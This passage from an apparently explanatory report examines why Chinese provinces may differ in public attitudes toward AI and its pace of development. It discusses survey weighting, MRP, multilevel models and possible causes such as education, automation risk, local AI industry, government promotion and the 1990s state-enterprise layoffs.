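| Rural, non-graduate | 15% | 47% | 40% |

Weighting the groups by their shares of the sample gives 27% support for slower development. Weighting them by their census shares gives 0.12 × 20 + 0.38 × 30 + 0.03 × 25 + 0.47 × 40, or about 33%. The online sample had too many town graduates, who were the least likely to want a slowdown.

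### What happened with the climate survey

Xia and colleagues estimated that the share of people who put climate change first ranged from 4.4% in Beijing to 11.5% in Yunnan in 2010, and from 16.9% in Guangdong to 40.1% in Liaoning in 2023. To test the method, they repeatedly drew samples of 50 to 200 responses from the survey data and compared MRP with simply averaging each province's responses. MRP had smaller errors at every sample size, which is good evidence that it works well with small samples. But the estimates were checked against answers from the same survey, so the test can't show whether people who fill in online questionnaires resemble other people in their province.

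Some of the estimates also seem inconsistent. Xia and colleagues say that concern rose most steeply in Guangdong, but Guangdong had the lowest share in 2023. Since no province was below 4.4% in 2010, its rise was at most 12.5 points, while Liaoning's was at least 28.6. The city estimates for 2023 range only from 18% to 28%, and a province can't reach 40% if all its cities are in that range. The province and city versions of the model used different population data, and their results evidently conflict. Anyone making a similar map for AI would need to check for such conflicts before naming the most cautious province.

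How much regional differences grew also depends on how they are measured. Between 2010 and 2023, the gap between the highest and lowest provinces widened from 7 percentage points to 23. But concern became much more common everywhere, and percentages have more room to differ when they are not close to zero. The odds of concern (the share who say yes divided by the share who say no) in the highest province were 2.8 times those in the lowest in 2010 and 3.3 times in 2023, a much smaller change. If support for slowing AI rose from 5% to 25% nationally, provincial gaps would probably widen in the same way, even if the provinces were no more divided than before.

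Researchers with access to the science literacy survey's individual answers could already use MRP to estimate each province's hope and worry about AI and support for its adoption, since the survey recorded age, schooling, residence and province. They still could not estimate views on pace. If the model uses economic output to predict opinion, its estimates for provinces with few respondents will partly follow economic output, whatever people there think. If researchers then found that richer provinces were keener on AI, the model's use of economic output might be the only reason.

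## What could explain the differences between provinces

Opinion may differ between two provinces only because different kinds of people live in them, which is called a composition effect. If graduates like AI more than other people do, support for it will be higher in Beijing than in Guizhou because Beijing has more graduates, even if graduates in the two places think alike. A context effect is a difference that remains among people of the same age, education and occupation. An electrician in Hangzhou may be more in favour of speeding up AI than an electrician of the same age and education in Lanzhou, perhaps because robots have made the Hangzhou electrician's factory safer.

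### How much the mix of residents can explain

The urban and rural results of the 2024 science literacy survey allow a rough estimate of how large a composition effect might be. Suppose 80% of people live in towns in one province and 50% in another, and that town residents answer alike in both, as do rural residents. In the more urban province, the share expecting AI to replace their job would be 0.8 × 38.1 + 0.2 × 48.7, or 40.2%. The other figures in this table come from the same calculation, using the percentages Tang and colleagues report.

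| Answer | Town residents | Rural residents | Province 80% urban | Province 50% urban | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to replace their job | 38.1% | 48.7% | 40.2% | 43.4% | 3.2 points |
| Very confident in China's AI | 44.0% | 50.8% | 45.4% | 47.4% | 2.0 points |

Gaps this small would be very hard to detect. According to Gao and colleagues, the survey planned to reach 300 people at home and 600 online in most provinces, regardless of population, so Tibet's planned sample was as large as Guangdong's. About half of all respondents answered the AI questions, which leaves roughly 440 people in a typical province. Under simple random sampling, the margin of error for the difference between two such provinces would be about 6.5 points. Reducing it to 3.2 points would require about 1,850 respondents in each province, and reducing it to 2 points, the size of the gap in confidence,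 would require about 4,600.

Even between the most and least urban provinces, the gap in expected job replacement would be slightly smaller than the margin of error. In the 2020 census, about 89% of people in Shanghai lived in urban areas, compared with 36% in Tibet. That difference would produce a gap of 5.7 points.

Differences in education lead to a similar estimate. About 42% of Beijing's residents had some higher education in 2020, compared with 11% in Guizhou. Nationally, support for adopting more AI is 12 points higher among university graduates than among people with primary schooling or less. If that whole gap applied to the additional 31% of Beijing's residents with higher education, support would be about 4 points higher there than in Guizhou. Adding this to the effect of urban residence would count some of the same people twice, because urban residents are better educated.

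If a good survey found people in Beijing 15 points more favorable toward AI than people in Guizhou, differences in education and urban living would probably not explain the whole gap. Age and occupation might explain some of the rest, and a context effect would become a serious possibility.

### What a multilevel model does

A multilevel model estimates both kinds of effect at once. It is the same kind of regression that researchers use to estimate provincial opinion from small samples, but here the aim is to find out why provinces differ. In its basic form, the answer of person i in province j is

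yᵢⱼ = β₀ + βxᵢⱼ + γzⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here β₀ is a starting value, xᵢⱼ represents the person's traits, such as age and schooling, and zⱼ represents the province's traits, such as average income. The coefficients β and γ measure how strongly these traits are linked to the answer. The provincial remainder uⱼ is what people in province j have in common that the listed traits don't explain, and eᵢⱼ is what is specific to the person.

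The researcher usually starts with a model that has no traits at all. If τ² is the variance of the provincial remainders and σ² is the variance among people within a province, the share of variation lying between provinces is

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The share of variation in opinion that lies between provinces is usually small, even when provinces differ noticeably. Suppose 40% of people nationally want faster development and provincial figures have a standard deviation of 4 points, so most lie between 32% and 48%. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the variance between provinces is 0.04² = 0.0016, or about 0.7% of the total. Knowing where someone lives would hardly help predict their answer, although an official comparing a province at 32% with one at 48% would see a large difference.

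The researcher then adds individual traits, followed by provincial ones, and watches how far the variance between provinces falls. These are invented results:

| Model | Standard deviation between provinces | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No traits | 5 points | 25 |
| With age, schooling, occupation and residence | 3 points | 9 |
| With provincial income as well | 2 points | 4 |

In this example the mix of residents accounts for 16 of the 25 units of variance, or 64%. Provincial income accounts for another 20%, and 16% remains unexplained. Because the unexplained part includes the effects of every trait the researcher did not measure, it does not prove that a distinct local culture is at work.

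Chinese researchers already use such models for other subjects. *Public Opinion and Expectations*, a study of public health education after Covid, includes region in this way to examine who supports training more public health professionals. The model can also let a personal trait matter more in some places than in others. In *How Does Automation Risk Shape Social Policy Preference*, Fan, Ning and He found that Chinese people at greater risk of automation were more likely to want the government to take responsibility for supporting the elderly. More generous local welfare appeared to strengthen this link, which would be a context effect.

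The effects of education and province are harder to separate than the equation implies. A province with good universities turns some of its residents into graduates, and any resulting change in their opinions appears in the model as an effect of education, not of the province.

### Five possible causes

No study has tested whether these factors affect views about the pace of AI development. Researchers have tested whether some of them affect broader attitudes to AI, but the evidence on the others covers only robots, jobs or political trust.

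| Possible cause | Prediction | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Income and education | Keener opinion in Beijing, Shanghai and the coastal provinces | Tested on AI attitudes, mostly between individuals |
| Jobs open to automation | More support for restraint where more jobs are at risk | Supported by related evidence, mainly about factory robots |
| Local AI industry and daily exposure | Keener opinion where AI companies are strong and people use their products | Related evidence for exposure, conjecture for industry |
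| Promotion by provincial governments | Keener opinion where officials promote AI most | Conjecture |
| Memory of the 1990s layoffs | Distinctive opinion in the northeast, in an uncertain direction | Conjecture |

### Income and education

People with savings can more easily treat AI as a convenience, and people with more schooling are more likely to have jobs in which it helps them. Living in a rich province may also affect poorer residents' views of AI, because they use its better-equipped hospitals and schools. Both effects would lead to more enthusiasm in the east.

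Knowledge of science declines from east to west. Gao and colleagues found that 17.59% of adults in eastern China were scientifically literate, compared with 14.35% in the centre and 12.81% in the west. The differences are modest, though, and the west improved fastest between 2023 and 2024.

The comparison of nurses in Beijing, Sichuan and Yunnan comes closest to testing whether local context affects attitudes. Because all the respondents were nurses, differences in occupation can't explain why attitudes were most positive in Beijing and least positive in Yunnan. But the nurses may have differed in age or training, and three provinces are too few to separate the effect of income from that of experience with hospital AI.

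Rural residents are poorer on average but have high confidence in China's AI, which counts against the simple version of this theory. However, the question about confidence concerned the national industry rather than their own lives.

### Jobs that machines could take over

People whose jobs are at risk might be expected to want slower development, but where they live depends on the type of AI. Chatbots threaten translators and programmers, many of whom work in Beijing and Shanghai, while industrial robots threaten assembly workers, many of whom work in Guangdong. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% of Americans. Worry about chatbots could therefore be distributed very differently across provinces from worry about robots, and respondents to a survey question about "AI" may have either in mind.

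The best evidence on how workers exposed to automation feel about it comes from Guangdong. Wu and Sun surveyed about 2,400 manufacturing workers in 19 cities for *Little to Lose* (2025), and 47% thought their jobs could be automated within five to ten years. Yet those who had experienced automation mostly welcomed it. Among them, 63% said it had made their work less strenuous and 54% said less dangerous. In units that had automated, 28% of workers had seen their pay rise and 7% had seen it fall.

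Migrant workers were less worried than local workers about losing their jobs to robots. This is partly because of the *hukou* system, which gives migrants less access to public services and usually leaves them with worse jobs. They had less to lose, many had land at home, and they thought it would be easier to find another job at least as good. That belief accounted for about 30% of the link between migrant status and worry.

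Nearly 90% of the surveyed factories in Guangdong reported labour shortages at the time. The same workers might have been much more anxious in a province with just as many robots but few vacancies. How easily people can find new jobs may therefore matter more than how many jobs are at risk.

Wu and Sun surveyed only one province, so they couldn't compare provinces. Local government offices distributed the questionnaires, and the survey left out workers who had already lost their jobs, who would be the most likely to resent the machines.

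Economists disagree about how robots have affected Chinese workers. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots* (2024), Giuntella, Lu and Wang found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced employment by 7% and hourly earnings by 8%. In *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China* (2026), Niño Zarazúa and Wang found that incomes were higher where exposure to imported robots was greater, and that people in routine jobs earned less, especially older and better-educated workers. Provinces that import many robots are usually modernising their industry in other ways, so the robots may explain little of the difference in income.

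Fan and colleagues' results suggest that some workers who do feel threatened would prefer a secure pension to a slowdown. In *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress*, a survey experiment about robots in China, people favoured government action on automation risk more in dangerous workplaces than in ordinary ones. Opinion in a mining province might therefore differ from opinion in one where most people work in offices, even if the same share of jobs were at risk.

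### Local AI companies and daily contact with AI

Living near a successful AI industry could make people keener on the technology, through jobs, pride or early access to new services. If so, Guangdong should be among the most enthusiastic provinces. China Policy's *how major provinces are deploying AI, robotics and low-altitude economies in 2026* describes a plan to use AI in every industry there, with the help of more than 1,600 core AI firms and the technology giants Huawei and Tencent.

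But a local industry doesn't guarantee contact with its products, as the indifference to data centres in Guizhou suggests. Chatbots work on any smartphone in any province, so daily exposure to AI may well be spread much more evenly across China than AI companies are.

The kind of contact people have with AI also varies. People's Daily reports that Anhui is developing AI for electric cars, while Henan wants its museums and tourist sites to offer AI-powered experiences. A family in Henan might meet AI mainly as a museum guide, which can do little harm, while a family in Anhui might meet it as software that steers a car at 100 kilometres an hour. The two families could form different opinions about how cautious developers should be, even if they encountered AI equally often. Contact can also turn people against AI, as it did with taxi drivers in Wuhan who resented competition from robotaxis.

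AI companies tend to open where there are already many graduates, and they attract more graduates. Enthusiasm for AI in a province might therefore come from the people who moved there for work, rather than from residents' experience of AI. Researchers could test the effect of experience by surveying two similar cities before and after a robotaxi service opens in one of them. If approval of AI rose by 6 points in that city and by 2 points in the other, the service might be responsible for about 4 points of the rise.

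### Promotion by provincial governments

Provincial officials can promote AI through local news, school lessons, exhibitions and subsidies, and residents may come to share their enthusiasm or just learn to repeat it. In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh counted more than 6,000 local policies between 2017 and May 2023 that mention AI, including over 500 that name it in the title. Richer and politically stronger provinces tended to respond faster to the national plan and to adapt it more to local conditions. Local governments cared mainly about their economies and did not share the central government's security ambitions.

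Many provinces promised more than the central government had asked for. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, added up the local targets for the size of the core AI industry in 2020 and got 429 billion yuan, almost three times the national target. Some of the excess may come from looser definitions of an AI company.

Almost every province promotes AI, so officials' efforts can explain differences in opinion only if some promote it harder or more persuasively than others. The 31 provincial plans for 2026–2030 mention AI more than 1,400 times, an average of about 45 times each. According to People's Daily, 27 provinces plan to build high-quality datasets and 23 plan to expand or improve computing infrastructure. Even the Party secretary of Guangxi, which Fu considers of limited relevance to the national industry, has said that the province "cannot be absent" from AI.

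Much of this effort also doesn't reach the public. Wu and Sun describe local rebates of 10% to 30% on the price of robots, which factory owners would notice but most other residents would not. In the map of online comments, the frequency of digital-economy terms in provincial government reports was almost unrelated to how people commented on AI. That is weak evidence against a large effect, because annual reports are a poor measure of what residents see and hear.

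Even a clear link between promotion and approval could have more than one explanation. Rich provinces can afford bigger programmes, and their residents may like AI for other reasons. Officials may also promote AI more boldly where they expect people to welcome it.

### Memory of the 1990s layoffs

The 1990s reform of state industry affected regions very differently. State-sector employment fell from 106.6 million in 1991 to 64.31 million in 2006, according to *Urban–rural social security, adult children's layoffs and older parents' health*. Many of those who lost their jobs lost benefits as well as wages. *Digital Divide of the Shattered "Iron Rice Bowl"* explains that state enterprises had promised permanent employment and provided medical care, transport and subsidised housing.

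The layoffs were concentrated in the northeastern provinces of Liaoning, Jilin and Heilongjiang. In *Boarding China's Last Bus* (2026), Qian writes that Liaoning was losing nearly 1,700 jobs a day at one stage, and that half of the 300,000 industrial workers in one district of Shenyang, the provincial capital, lost their jobs. In the same decade, the Pearl River Delta in Guangdong became the "world factory". Its economy grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, and its population grew from 20 million to 43 million.

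These memories could affect opinion on AI in opposite ways. Promises about AI may remind a former steelworker in Shenyang of the promises made before he lost his job, and he may want AI development to slow down. Or he may have concluded, in line with Qian's account of the national mood, that people who hesitate get left behind, and urge his daughter to learn AI at once. Unless researchers choose one prediction in advance, they could make the theory fit almost any result from the northeast.

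There is fairly good evidence that the effects of such experiences last. *The Political Cost of Market-Oriented Reforms* finds that people in Chinese counties with more privatisation trust their local government less, and that this distrust has passed to the next generation. The study attributes the distrust more to corruption and broken socialist promises than to people's own financial losses. *Trust we lost* finds a similar pattern in East Germany, where people who lost their jobs through privatisation were less trusting up to 30 years after reunification.

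Layoffs might have reduced trust, lower trust might make AI seem riskier, and people who see more risk might want slower development. Evidence for the second step comes from *How can social trust systems reduce the public's AI risk perception?* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2025), which uses a 2023 Chinese survey to link social trust with seeing less risk in AI. The last step is doubtful, since perceived risk barely reduced acceptance of AI in the Academy of Social Sciences' household survey. Trust in a county government is also different from trust in an AI company or the central government.

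If opinion in the northeast proved unusually cautious, a weak job market or an older population today might explain it better than memories of the unemployment caused by reforms of state-owned enterprises (SOEs). *Business Environment after SOE Reforms* (Xu and Xu, 2024) found that cities where the reforms caused more unemployment had fewer foreign businesses after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The northeast's share of the national population fell from 8.66% in 1990 to 7.9% in 2016, partly because people moved away.

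A multilevel model could control for present income and age, but if the layoffs made people poorer, controlling for income would remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for. It would be better to start by comparing counties in Liaoning that had more layoffs with those that had fewer. The researcher could also compare people who were working in 1998 with those born later.

### Why provincial averages can mislead

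Correlations between provincial averages do not show what individuals think. This invented example gives the share of people who want faster AI development:

| Province | Share living in towns | Town residents in favour | Rural residents in favour | Provincial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 55% | 50% |

The more urban province is 12 points keener on AI, yet in both provinces town residents are 10 points less keen than rural residents. A reader who saw only the provincial averages would probably conclude that town life makes people like AI, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. The same pattern may explain how more urban provinces could produce more positive comments about AI while, in the science literacy survey, rural residents were more confident than townspeople in China's AI. The two findings are about different things, but both could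 be true even if they were about the same opinion.

Migration makes provincial figures even harder to interpret. A pollster in Shenzhen may count a woman as a resident of Guangdong even though she grew up in Sichuan and plans to return there. Migration can also change the level of support in the province people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. If half of 1,000 adults want faster AI development and 100 people move away, including 80 who want this, support among those who stay falls to about 47%.

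Finally, there are only 31 provinces, and the possible causes tend to occur together. Beijing is rich, well educated and full of AI companies, so looking at Beijing alone can't reveal which of these matters. If the correlation between income and the size of the AI industry across provinces were 0.9, the uncertainty about the effect of each would be about 2.3 times as large as if they were unrelated. Surveying more people would make each provincial average more accurate, but income and the size of the AI industry would still be just as correlated.

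Sampling error weakens the evidence further. With 31 provinces, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose a provincial trait has a true correlation of 0.5 with opinion, and true opinion varies across provinces with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With about 440 respondents per province, sampling error would reduce the expected observed correlation to about 0.39, only just above the threshold.

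Following people who move would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could interview workers in Liaoning, then repeat the questions with those who later settle in Guangdong. If the migrants' views became closer to those of their new neighbours while the views of similar people who stayed did not, local conditions would be the more likely cause. If the migrants' views hardly changed, upbringing or memory would be a more plausible explanation. People who choose to move may have been more optimistic from the start, so the study would still need to account for that.
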